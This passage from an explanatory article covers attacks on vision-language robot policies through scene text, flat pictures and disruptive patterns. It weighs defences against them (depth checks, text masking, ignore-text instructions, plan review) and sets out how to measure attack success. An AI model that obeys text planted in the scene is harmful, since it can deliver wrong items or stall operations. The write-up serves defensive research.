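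Even good depth readings are of limited use against misleading words and patterns. They can show that a label is flat, but not that a solid tin contains soup instead of beans. If a pattern makes the robot choose milk instead of ketchup, comparing the chosen object's size with that of the named target might reveal the mistake. This comparison isn't possible if the robot never attempts a grasp.

By contrast, defences against written notes can miss pictures. Samarakoon and colleagues found that covering all detected text before the image reached the model reduced successful attacks to zero in 5,400 trials. This would leave a photograph of an apple untouched, and it could stop a robot from using labels to tell apple juice from orange juice.

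Telling the models to ignore text in the scene worked well for Gemini and Qwen, but GPT-4o still followed the note in 6.7% of trials. A similar warning about pictures might work less well, because the model would first have to recognise that the apple was a picture. In the mirror tests, telling policies that the visible objects were reflections did not reliably help.

The group also had the same model review each plan against the original command, which reduced successful attacks by 85% to 100%. This works when a note causes the robot to plan to put a banana in the wrong basket, because the plan contradicts the command. But if the robot mistakes a photograph of an apple for a real one, its plan to pick up the apple matches the command, and a reviewer looking at the same image may approve it.

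Protecting a robot from misleading pictures, text and disruptive patterns would therefore take more than one defence. The geometric check is the best candidate for pictures, but the robot would also need separate text handling and testing with disruptive patterns.

### Would ordinary pictures work as an attack?

The closest published test is the detergent experiment by Li and colleagues, who ran it to compare policies, not to simulate an attack. Their result makes a deliberate attack plausible, but it can't show how often one would succeed against a current robot.

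An attack study would also need a different measure from a test of accidental confusion, because a low average rate could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a policy reliably reaches for only 5% of pictures. A person who could test 20 independently chosen pictures on a similar robot would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one that worked. Researchers should therefore report the results for each picture, including the worst one, and retest the most successful pictures to rule out luck.

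A flat picture would probably do only modest harm in many settings. But repeated attempts to grasp it could hold up a packing line, and a picture stuck on the wrong solid object could cause the robot to deliver the wrong item.

The robot studies here describe experiments rather than real incidents. Nassi and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind on cars outside research, but that was almost seven years ago. Incidents with grasping robots could be hard to recognise, because a log may record a reach for a picture as a failed pick. Saving the camera image and the planned grasp point after each failure would let an operator see whether the robot had reached for a picture.
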